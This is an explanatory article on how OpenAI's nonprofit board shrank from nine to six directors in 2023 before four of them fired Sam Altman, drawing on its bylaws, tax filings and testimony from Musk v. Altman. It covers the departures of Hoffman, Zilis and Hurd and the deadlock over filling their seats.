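# How OpenAI's board shrank to six in 2023 before it fired Sam Altman

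## How did OpenAI's board work, and who sat on it at the start of 2023?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. In 2023 that charity, OpenAI, Inc., still controlled the for-profit company that employed most of the staff and took investors' money, so the charity's board could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive of the whole enterprise. The board had nine members in January 2023. Three had left by mid-July: Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining six did not elect replacements. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six fired Altman, and he returned to the job within five days.

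The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, none of whom worked for OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" in his communications. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, which he chaired. Brockman had not known in advance about the meeting to fire Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. Over the weekend employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Sutskever had written the board a memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, but he signed the letter asking for Altman's return and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Altman came back as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and Toner, McCauley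 and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives the number of voting directors as three.

Sutskever gave that testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their duty to devote the charity's assets to its mission. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the claim at $150 billion. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, so it did not decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman. The case is useful here because Zilis, Toner, Sutskever and Altman had to answer questions about the board under oath.

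### A company whose investors had no vote

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation without stock, so it has no shareholders who could vote its directors out. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to take money from investors, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and could not raise them as a charity. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

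The subsidiary was a limited partnership, which the charity ran as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. They also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its founding charter came before their returns, and the paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this.

By 2023 the structure had more layers, but the nonprofit still controlled it. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the structure from late 2022, which showed that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms. On the first page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), OpenAI warned investors in one company in the group that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. A backer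 of Microsoft's size would ordinarily ask for a board seat and get one. The nonprofit board did not have to grant it, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explained, and Microsoft had no seat when the board fired Altman. An investor told Fortune that nobody had informed the investors beforehand.

Investors had no vote, but they had other leverage. They could withhold future money, and Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's technology. This leverage mattered a good deal after the firing. Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI LP, and Hoffman was a director, but he served as an individual with the same legal duty as the others. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that each director had to act to further the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board), and that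 the charity's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

The board had considerable formal power. It would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the firing. The board also voted on the largest contracts. Zilis testified that she had voted for the 2023 agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion, and she described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest. The two men disclosed the interest and did not vote, according to the trial report by Local News Matters (2026). But Toner said in her deposition that she "was used to the board not being informed about things."

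### The bylaws of 2016

The charity's bylaws, its internal rules on how directors come and go, are public in their original version of 4 January 2016. They are in California's registry of charities, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under these rules the directors were also the corporation's only "members", and the members alone could elect directors, remove them, set their number and amend the bylaws. In other words, the board chose itself. (The certificate of incorporation, filed four weeks earlier, had provided for no members at all, so the founding papers do not quite agree.)

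Members elected directors by a majority vote of those present. Elections were meant to be annual, but a director stayed in office until a successor took over. The bylaws allowed members to fill a vacancy but did not require them to. A tied vote would therefore elect nobody and leave every sitting director in office.

Members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. Board meetings required notice to every director, either 48 hours by telephone or email or four days by post. But the members could instead act in writing, "without a meeting, without prior notice, and without a vote", if enough of them signed to have passed the decision with everyone present. A majority of the directors could therefore remove a colleague by signing a written decision, without telling that colleague in advance.

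Dismissing the chief executive was formally separate from removing him as a director. He was an officer of the charity who served at the pleasure of the board, and the board could act in writing only if every director consented. But a majority could first remove him and his allies from the board in writing and then, as the only directors left, agree unanimously to dismiss him. The four may not have done it in that order. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay from the day after the firing, Loeber writes that they removed Altman from both positions at one meeting and Brockman from the board at another a few minutes later.

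Some of these rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, but OpenAI was listing eight directors by March 2019, so the members had either amended the rules by then or were ignoring them. No amended version from before the firing seems to be public. The majority rule very probably survived until 2023, because *Non-profit motives* gives it as the rule in force, and so does an analysis that Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, prepared for the trial. Drecksler (2026) summarizes that analysis in a trade newsletter piece, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, and reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, when new bylaws required two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors. There is less evidence that the clause on acting without notice survived, since it comes from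 the 2016 text.

### From two directors to nine

Musk and Altman were the only directors when OpenAI started, as co-chairs. Holden Karnofsky joined in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. Musk left in February 2018, officially to avoid a future conflict with the AI work of his car company, Tesla. OpenAI (2018) then named a board of four, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, and promised to add another director soon and more over time. D'Angelo joined that April, and Hoffman, McCauley and Sue Yoon, who worked in technology, joined around the same time. Yoon left in late 2019. Hurd and Toner joined in 2021, and Karnofsky resigned that autumn because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber suspects from this and the timing that Karnofsky picked her for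 his seat. Loeber found no changes to the board in 2022.

These were the nine directors in January 2023:

| Director | Joined | Occupation | Employee or independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Employee |
| Greg Brockman | 2017 | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Employee |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2017 or early 2018 | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Employee |
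| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Independent |
| Tasha McCauley | 2018 | Technology entrepreneur | Independent |
| Reid Hoffman | 2018 or early 2019 | Partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm | Independent |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020 (possibly 2019) | Executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company | Independent |
| Will Hurd | 2021 | Former congressman and CIA officer | Independent |
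| Helen Toner | 2021 | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Independent |

The charity's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, list all nine people as directors for 2022. The 2023 filing lists them again, along with the newcomers, because a filing covers anyone who served for part of the year. Hoffman, the first to leave, was therefore still a director when 2023 began.

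The joining dates are less certain, especially Zilis's. OpenAI named her as a director in its post of 11 March 2019, but Loeber found that its new homepage that day listed Yoon on the board and not Zilis. The tax filing for 2019 also lists Yoon but not Zilis, who first appears in the filing for 2020. At the trial, Zilis gave 2020 as the year she joined. That is the better date, because sworn testimony and a tax return together are stronger evidence than a blog post. Nobody seems to have explained why the post named her a year early, though it may be because she had been an unpaid adviser since OpenAI's early days.

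Hoffman's case is similar but less odd. His LinkedIn profile gives March 2018 as the date he joined, but he is missing from that year's filing and first appears in the next one. The early filings give Sutskever's title as "Research Dir.", which could refer to his job rather than a board seat, so the first firm evidence that he was on the board is OpenAI's announcement of February 2018.

### The promise of an independent majority

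In the same Senate testimony, Altman said that "the board remains majority independent" and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, but he did not define independence further. Whether a director worked for the company is a plainer test than equity alone, because accounts differ on who could hold equity. OpenAI's 2019 rule allowed only a minority of directors to have a financial stake at any one time, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune reported in November 2023 that no director could have a stake.

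Even a director who passes that test can have ties. ProPublica lists fees of $200,000 for Zilis in 2020 and $75,000 each for Zilis and Hurd in 2022, while the other four outside directors were unpaid. Zilis also worked for Musk and had children with him. In 2022 the board considered whether she should stay and decided she could. Loeber also objected to the three outside directors who remained in November 2023. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI, and McCauley and Toner both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. He thought it wrong for two of six directors to share such a strong affiliation, since it made their votes predictable. He called the centre "highly ideological", and a reader replied beneath his essay that it was not so simple. These are fair questions about judgement,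 but none of the three relied on Altman for a salary, which was arguably the kind of independence that mattered for a board that might have to dismiss him.

By that measure, six of OpenAI's nine directors were independent in January 2023 and three were employees. By the time Altman spoke to the Senate in May, Hoffman and Zilis had left, and the independent majority had narrowed to four against three. Hurd's resignation in July ended the majority that Altman had described in May. The board then had three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

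## Why did Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd leave?

Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023, officially because of conflicts with other AI projects, as Musk had in 2018 and Karnofsky in 2021. Hurd left in July to run for president. There is some evidence, of uneven quality, that Altman prompted Hoffman and Zilis to leave.

### Hoffman's other AI companies

Hoffman announced in an online post on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving. Malay Mail (2023) reported the next day that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding start-ups, such as the presentation generator Tome, that paid for OpenAI's tools. If OpenAI gave a Greylock company a better price or earlier access than its rivals, people could suspect that a director had arranged it, and a charity is not supposed to enrich its directors. NECN quoted Hoffman asking whether his seat might "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement".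 He added that the board had carefully avoided conflicts so far, and that he was stepping down to avoid future ones.

This explanation is about OpenAI's customers, but Hoffman also had an interest in a competitor. He had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* dates the company to 2022. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) says Hoffman launched it two months after he left OpenAI's board, which must be wrong, since Malay Mail already called him its co-founder in March. Axios also notes that Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, so he also had a duty to OpenAI's largest backer.

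A director's ties to a competitor are harder to manage than ties to a customer. OpenAI's directors could learn about unreleased models and contracts, though less than one might expect if Toner's testimony is right. Hoffman would have had to keep all of that information out of his dealings with Inflection.

Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account of his departure. Published two days after the firing, it cited unnamed people familiar with the situation, who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection and told people that it existed largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment through a spokeswoman, and Altman did not respond.

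The two accounts are compatible. Altman could have insisted because of the conflict that Hoffman described in public, and Hoffman could have agreed to present the decision as his own. If Semafor's sources are right, Hoffman resigned under pressure, but nobody has reported a vote against him. Altman had one of nine votes and would have needed four more for the majority required to remove a director, so a reader who commented beneath Loeber's essay that Altman "forced him out" went a little too far. It seems unlikely that Altman's own side invented the story, because in it he pushes out an experienced colleague who might have defended him. Still, Semafor did not name any of its sources for it.

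Semafor's writer thought the conflict was not serious enough to justify Hoffman's leaving. The writer reasoned that Hoffman did not run Inflection day to day and that its failure would barely have affected his wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI. The writer also thought a director of his experience was worth the appearance of a conflict. Fortune (2023), in a December article on boardroom conflicts in Silicon Valley, was more critical of such overlaps and implied that Hoffman's role at Inflection was fairly hands-on. It said that they may breach the principles of good governance but are legal, because the US ban on competitors sharing a director covers only publicly traded companies. That reading of the law is doubtful, because the ban, in Section 8 of the Clayton Act, depends on whether the corporations compete and how large they are, and has no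 exception for private ones. But Hoffman's stated concern was how his seat would look, and Karnofsky's resignation was a precedent for that.

Hoffman probably left in March, when he announced his exit, though the date is slightly uncertain. Loeber noticed that Hoffman's LinkedIn profile lists January as his departure date, so he may have stepped back then and told the public later. But Semafor's sources placed Altman's request in the spring, which would make no sense if Hoffman had already left, and the profile's date for his joining doesn't match the tax filings.

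### Zilis and Musk's rival company

Zilis had a conflict of interest when she joined the board because she worked for Musk, who had quit OpenAI on bad terms. Around the time he left in 2018, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He said yes, and that he planned to hire some of its employees. OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly showed the jury this exchange, according to a *Washington Post* article reposted by SarkariForms.

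The exchange dates from before she was a director. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported her testimony that once on the board, she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk. At the trial she was also asked about a text in which she told Musk that Microsoft was not in control under its deal with OpenAI. She accepted that the text existed but said "it's not in my neurons", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Their entry does not date the text, and Microsoft first invested in 2019, before she joined the board, so the text does not necessarily contradict her testimony.

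The board first considered removing Zilis in 2022. That July, a Business Insider reporter told her the outlet was about to publish court filings naming Musk as the father of her twins, and she called Altman. (She recalled telling Brockman too, but he recalled learning it from the press.) Brockman testified that some directors thought this was grounds for removing her. He, Altman and Sutskever argued that she should stay. He said she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic, and that "we trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control."

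Support from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever probably kept Zilis on the board. The board had nine members at the time, so removing her at a full meeting would have taken five votes. If those three voted to keep her, her opponents needed all five other directors, whether or not Zilis voted. The three also had a practical reason to keep her, since they relied on her to get through to Musk. As late as 2023, Altman asked her whether he should "tweet something nice about Elon".

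Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, told the *Post* that it was unusual for a director not to disclose such a tie, because people should not judge their own conflicts of interest. This is a fair criticism of Zilis. The board may deserve criticism too, because it kept her even though she told it about the tie only hours before a news story was due.

By early 2023 Musk was setting up a competitor to OpenAI, the company that became xAI, and trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers for it. In February Zilis texted a friend, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw". She explained that Musk's "effort has become well known", and she saw "nothing to be done" now that the father of her children was starting a competitor and meant to hire away OpenAI's staff. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that she was "bummed" about it.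 The friend suggested that Musk should put her on the new company's board instead.

Zilis resigned on 23 March 2023, according to Loeber, and her LinkedIn profile also lists March. Outsiders could only guess why. Benzinga mentioned speculation about the quarrel between Musk and Altman, and noted a February report in The Information, a technology news site, that Musk was approaching researchers about a laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. Other commentators blamed the eight-month-old news about the twins. The reader who commented on Loeber's essay thought she left because Musk had broken a contract between Twitter and OpenAI and begun to attack OpenAI. Zilis's own explanation settles most of the question, because she gave Musk's rival company as the reason in private texts written before she resigned, when no lawsuit was in prospect.

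It is less clear who raised the matter. Zilis said in her sworn pretrial deposition that she resigned "because I picked up a call from Sam". Altman told her he had heard that Musk was starting a competitor, and she replied that if it was true, this was the time to resign. But *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) reported that she did not remember the call when she testified in court in May 2026.

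Lopatto clearly did not believe her, and wrote that she had recovered other memories since the deposition that helped Musk's case. In their live coverage, Robertson and colleagues also reported that her answers in court often differed slightly from her earlier ones, and that Musk's lawyers were representing her. She had briefly been a plaintiff in the suit. None of this proves that she was lying about the call, and forgetting a conversation is different from denying it. But Altman probably did call, because the deposition is the better evidence. It is specific, she gave it under oath, and it fits a text from February 2023 in which she wrote that Musk's plans had become well known.

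It is unclear whether Altman pressed Zilis to leave. By her account, he told her what he had heard and she concluded on her own that she should go, though he presumably had some idea of what she would say when he called.

OpenAI also alleged that Zilis had known about Musk's plans before the public did (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Her texts could support this, because "has become well known" sounds like something a person would say if they already knew, but she could equally have just heard the news along with everyone else. Lopatto found it unbelievable that Musk would never have mentioned the company to her, a reasonable inference from how couples usually behave. If the allegation is true, Zilis stayed on the board for a time with a conflict she knew was disqualifying, and left when Altman found out. Either way, she had to leave because of Musk's company.

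### Hurd's presidential campaign

Hurd's departure is the simplest of the three to explain. He had joined in May 2021, when OpenAI (2021) said it wanted expertise in public policy as well as technology. He entered the race for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination on 22 June 2023 (Weissert, 2023). On 13 July, Bloomberg Law reported that he had left OpenAI's board. Loeber gives that as the date he resigned, and writes that Hurd cited the need to focus on politics and his campaign.

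US charity law did not compel Hurd to resign, though the reader who commented on Loeber's essay thought it had more or less forced him out. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which bars such charities from taking part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. A charity that breaks this rule can lose its tax exemption. The ban applies to the organisation, so a director may run for office in a personal capacity as long as the charity does not lend its money, staff, publications or name to the campaign. Hurd also seems to have remained a director for up to three weeks after announcing his candidacy, which would have been strange if everyone involved thought the two roles were legally incompatible.

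Hurd still had good reasons to leave. OpenAI would have had to be careful about every public event where he appeared as a director and anything it published about him. A presidential campaign also takes up nearly all of a candidate's time. And as president, Hurd would have had power over AI regulation, which could determine whether OpenAI succeeded or failed. He has since called for the government to require permits for powerful AI systems, like those for nuclear power plants, and has said that a briefing he received as an OpenAI director "freaked" him out, according to The Hill.

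Hurd gave up his campaign in October, only three months after leaving the board. Loeber did not know what to make of this. The reader answered, persuasively, that presidential campaigns are short and brutal, and that Hurd's had failed. The reader had also found no evidence that Hurd left the board for any reason other than the stated one. Hurd could hardly have known in July that he would be free again before the board fired Altman.

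### Did the exits have a common cause?

OpenAI's success was part of the reason Hoffman and Zilis left, though three resignations in about four months looked suspicious to Loeber, especially at a company that seemed to be "the rocketship of the century". After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more start-ups wanted to build on OpenAI's models, and Hoffman's firm, Greylock, was funding some of them. Musk, to whom Zilis had close ties, was recruiting researchers to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Such ties were tolerable while OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory, but they became much harder to defend once it had the most talked-about product in the industry. Inflection is a partial exception, since Hoffman had co-founded it in 2022 and it would have been a conflict anyway. Hurd left to run for president, a decision that had little to do with OpenAI's success or these conflicts.

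Altman is the other possible common cause of the departures. Semafor's unnamed sources said he insisted that Hoffman leave, and Zilis testified in a deposition that he made the call that led her to resign. The evidence about Zilis is stronger, since it is sworn and documents back up her motive, but what she described is milder than what Semafor reported about Hoffman. No comparable evidence ties Altman to Hurd's exit. The public record on Hurd consists of his campaign launch, his resignation and the reason he gave for it.

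Altman certainly cared who sat on the board, but there are reasons to doubt that he was clearing it of people he did not want. His biographer Keach Hagey spoke of a "year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. If she meant the year before the firing, the struggle began before any of the three had left. But Altman had argued for keeping Zilis only months earlier, when he had an easy excuse to drop her. Hoffman, an investor who was optimistic about AI, would also have been a strange person to remove if Altman wanted a friendlier board.

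More likely, Altman enforced the rule against conflicts when a competitor was involved, though the board did not apply it evenly. D'Angelo kept his seat despite Poe, which Loeber considered a more direct conflict than Hoffman's investments. Inflection is the closer comparison, since its chatbot and Poe both competed with ChatGPT, although Poe also used OpenAI's models. Hoffman left while D'Angelo stayed, so a conflict alone cannot explain who left. If Altman did push Hoffman out, he presumably also expected some say in who filled the empty seat.

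## Why were the three seats not filled?

The directors looked for new colleagues in 2023 but could not agree on whom to elect. The independent directors wanted an expert on AI safety, and Altman mostly suggested people from business. Each side probably blocked the other's candidates. Most of the detail comes from Toner and McCauley, who both voted to fire Altman, so there is clearer evidence of his delays than of their vetoes.

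On 21 November 2023, four days after the firing, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in *The New York Times* that the directors had vetted four candidates for one position but could not agree on who should fill it. Their sources were two people familiar with the board's deliberations. The stalemate divided Altman and Brockman further from the other directors. It kept the board at six but did not shrink it to six, since Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left for other reasons. The software developer Willison took the dispute to be the cause of the shrinkage in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a blog post that borrows the newspaper's headline.

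Two days before the *Times* article, Semafor cited several unnamed people who said that Altman had been trying to add directors in recent months. Their account alone suggests that he wanted to fill the seats and somebody stopped him. They spoke while OpenAI executives were negotiating for his return, but Toner later confirmed part of their account under oath, saying that Altman had proposed candidates.

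### The candidates

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), which quotes depositions unsealed in *Musk v. Altman*, lists four AI safety experts whom OpenAI considered for the board. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Paul Christiano led safety research on language models at OpenAI before he left to found the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley, and Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where Toner had also worked. Heath gives these names in a heading, but the testimony he quotes beneath it names none of them, so it is unclear who proposed them or how far each one got.

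These may not be the four candidates in the *Times* article. The newspaper did not name its four, and the directors seriously considered at least one other person, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Taylor joined the board when Altman returned.

McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor while the board was trying to expand, in the months before the firing. She recalled that D'Angelo interviewed him, and thought Taylor himself may have raised a concern in that conversation because he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. McCauley hedged nearly every part of this, and she did not say whether the board rejected Taylor, he withdrew, or the idea lapsed. She said that when the board was settling the terms of Altman's return, she doubted that Taylor could make decisions that weren't "partial to Sam".

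Hurd was also a possible candidate. According to Toner, Altman expected him to rejoin the board after his presidential campaign, and wanted to give the campaign several hundred thousand dollars of his own money in the meantime. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner said that even considering it showed "total disregard for the board's independence".

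The proposal must date from Hurd's 2023 campaign, since Toner spoke of his coming "back onto the board". Heath's heading wrongly places it before Hurd first joined, when he was supposedly still in Congress. Hurd had left Congress by the time he joined in May 2021, and Toner, who joined after him, would not have been there to object.

If Altman was counting on Hurd's return, he had little reason to look for someone else for that seat. This may help explain why the *Times* described a search for one position when three were vacant. Hurd's campaign ended in October, but he had not returned when the board fired Altman more than a month later. Perhaps the other directors no longer wanted Hurd, or there was too little time.

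### Safety or business experience

The independent directors had good reason to want a safety expert, because none of the three was a technical AI researcher and they depended on OpenAI's employees to tell them whether a model was safe to release. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). A director who understood the tests could have judged the results without relying on Altman's summary.

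They also had grounds to distrust that summary. The blogger Zvi gives an example in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's March 2025 article in *The Wall Street Journal*. Altman said that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner checked and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Toner recalled that Altman's candidates generally had "more of a commercial startup background", which was also a reasonable thing to look for in 2023. OpenAI had just become a large consumer business, and Hoffman, its most experienced investor, had left the board. The company was also under pressure to earn money. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing that Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the $10 billion investment. D'Angelo was the only independent director running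 a sizeable technology company.

With three seats empty, the board could have compromised by electing a safety expert and a business figure together. No such proposal has become public. The directors may have cared less about a candidate's expertise than about whom the candidate would side with.

### An argument that probably began in 2022

The disagreement over who belonged on the board seems to have started before anyone left. Toner testified that between the summer of 2022 and April 2023, the board discussed several times which conflicts of interest were acceptable. It needed to settle this because many potential directors, as well as existing ones, were involved with AI companies. So the board was probably discussing possible recruits while it still had nine members, though this does not prove that it was already looking for a safety expert.

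Other evidence also points to 2022. Metz and colleagues wrote that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year, which fits Hagey's description of a year-long power struggle over its membership. In October 2022, Sutskever told Altman and Brockman that he "felt betrayed" by Hoffman's decision to found a competitor. Altman was more forgiving, calling Hoffman "generally a good board member", but he thought Hoffman had been careless because he liked collecting status. The board may already have been looking for new members that year, but it recruited none.

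McCauley said the effort was meant to "expand" the board by adding independent members and a safety expert. If the plan went back to 2022, the safety expert would have been a tenth director. After three directors left, the argument shifted from enlarging the board to who would control a smaller one.

By April 2023 the board had agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Inflection trained such models, whereas D'Angelo's company ran Poe on models that other firms had trained. This explains why the board treated Hoffman and D'Angelo differently better than favouritism does. The rule would also have made it awkward to elect Hendrycks after July, when Musk launched xAI with him as an adviser.

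But Altman emailed the board that same April to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict had grown too large. Toner replied that Poe did not meet the standard they had discussed. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman to speak to D'Angelo about these problems before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had not tried to solve them and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models.

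Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. She may be right, since they gave two different reasons and Altman did not follow up on the second. But she was guessing at their motives, and Altman's complaint about Anthropic was a real commercial concern. Altman was clearly trying to open up another seat a few weeks after Hoffman and Zilis left, so he was apparently not worried that the board was getting too small.

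### Who was blocking whom?

One explanation for the empty seats is that the independent directors turned down anyone they thought was loyal to Altman. McCauley's doubts about Taylor support this, as does the evidence that Altman kept suggesting people. Altman had run Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known start-up programme, and knew a large share of the people qualified to oversee a fast-growing technology company. If the directors rejected people for knowing him well, they ruled out much of that group. They accepted Taylor in November 2023, but by then most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, so this is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about him.

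The independent directors' caution was still reasonable, and if McCauley's memory is right, Taylor saw the difficulty himself. Altman's plan to donate to Hurd's campaign must have made them warier. But nobody has produced a list of the people Altman proposed, so it is impossible to tell whether the directors rejected a few close associates or almost everyone he named.

The opposite explanation is that Altman and Brockman stalled any candidate who might have supervised them more closely. When a lawyer asked Toner whether Altman had been "dragging his feet" in the discussions, she said that was a fair description. The lawyer then asked whether his actions had left the board deadlocked over adding a safety expert. She didn't go quite that far, but said he had "contributed" significantly to the deadlock. She also testified that the board often learned things late, which had convinced her that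 Altman was not motivated to help it do its job, as Robertson and colleagues reported.

McCauley was even more careful. When a lawyer asked whether Altman's "foot-dragging" over the safety expert was one of the incidents behind the firing, she replied that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". She thus confirmed that the search had failed and that this mattered to her, but she did not say in her own words that Altman had caused it. At the trial she listed a broader complaint, his resistance to oversight, among the board's main concerns, according to Local News Matters.

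The case against Brockman is weaker. He supported removing D'Angelo, and the *Times* described him as siding with Altman in the stalemate. But in the testimony that Heath quotes, no one accuses him of delaying a candidate.

These two explanations largely describe the same events from opposite sides. A director who insists on further interviews for a candidate he dislikes will look obstructive to those who want the candidate and careful to those who don't. The evidence favours the view that each side blocked the other's candidates. The evidence is stronger for Altman's delays, because Toner described them under oath, but she was answering leading questions about a man she had voted to dismiss. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo do not seem to have publicly given their own accounts of the search. In court, Altman defended his character in general, rejecting the testimony that he was dishonest and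 calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

D'Angelo's account would probably be the most useful. He interviewed Taylor, voted to fire Altman, and stayed on the board with Taylor after Altman returned.

### Was anyone in a hurry?

It is also possible that nobody treated the vacancies as urgent. Zvi made the best argument for this, at least about Altman. He counted five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. The five were presumably Altman himself, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. Altman could have used that majority to elect more allies, and he knew plenty of qualified ones. Instead he let three of the five leave without replacing them, which Zvi called "a truly epic level of incompetence".

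That is too harsh, because those five were not a reliable bloc. Zilis had close ties to Musk, and she testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. She also had doubts about the proposed deal with Helion. If Semafor's sources are right that Altman was pushing Hoffman out, Hoffman might have been reluctant to help him fill the board with his friends. Still, Zvi has identified a real puzzle, which is why Altman was so slow to get more votes if he believed he needed them.

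The numbers support Zvi's point for part of the year. From late March until Hurd resigned in July, the board had seven members, so a vote by all seven could not have ended in a tie. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have elected a director with Hurd's support, and so could D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Neither group did. Either Hurd would not take sides, the directors wanted broad agreement before electing anyone, or they thought they had time. Altman was also travelling and raising money for much of the year, which probably slowed the process.

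The board had filled seats faster before, so its usual pace doesn't fully explain the long vacancies of 2023. D'Angelo joined about two months after Musk left in 2018, and Toner replaced Karnofsky almost immediately in 2021. A lack of urgency probably explains some of the delay in the spring, but it can't explain why the directors had not added anyone by the autumn, after months of vetting candidates and arguing about them.

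After July the board had six members, so a candidate needed four votes if everyone took part. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were one vote short. Sutskever was the obvious person to join them, since Metz and colleagues described him as deeply concerned that AI could one day destroy humanity. In November he cast the fourth vote to fire Altman, and the same four could have elected a safety expert at any time that autumn. Until shortly before the firing, Sutskever must have either disliked the candidates or been unwilling to outvote Altman.

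## Did the smaller board make the firing possible?

The smaller board made the firing much easier and may have made it possible. In January 2023, the four directors who later dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. By the end of March, their four votes were enough. Sutskever has since testified that he was waiting for roughly this change. But the departures do not explain why the four wanted Altman gone, or why they acted in November rather than in the spring.

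### How many votes it took

If a majority of the sitting directors decides, as the bylaws very probably provided, the count changed only once in 2023:

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Were the four enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until Hoffman left in early March | 9 | 5 | No |
| Until Zilis left on 23 March | 8 | 5 | No |
| Until Hurd left in July | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Until the firing on 17 November | 6 | 4 | Yes |

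Hoffman's exit removed a probable vote for Altman but left the number of votes needed to fire him at five. Zilis's exit three weeks later lowered that number to four. If Altman did prompt both of them to leave, he helped make it easier for the board to fire him.

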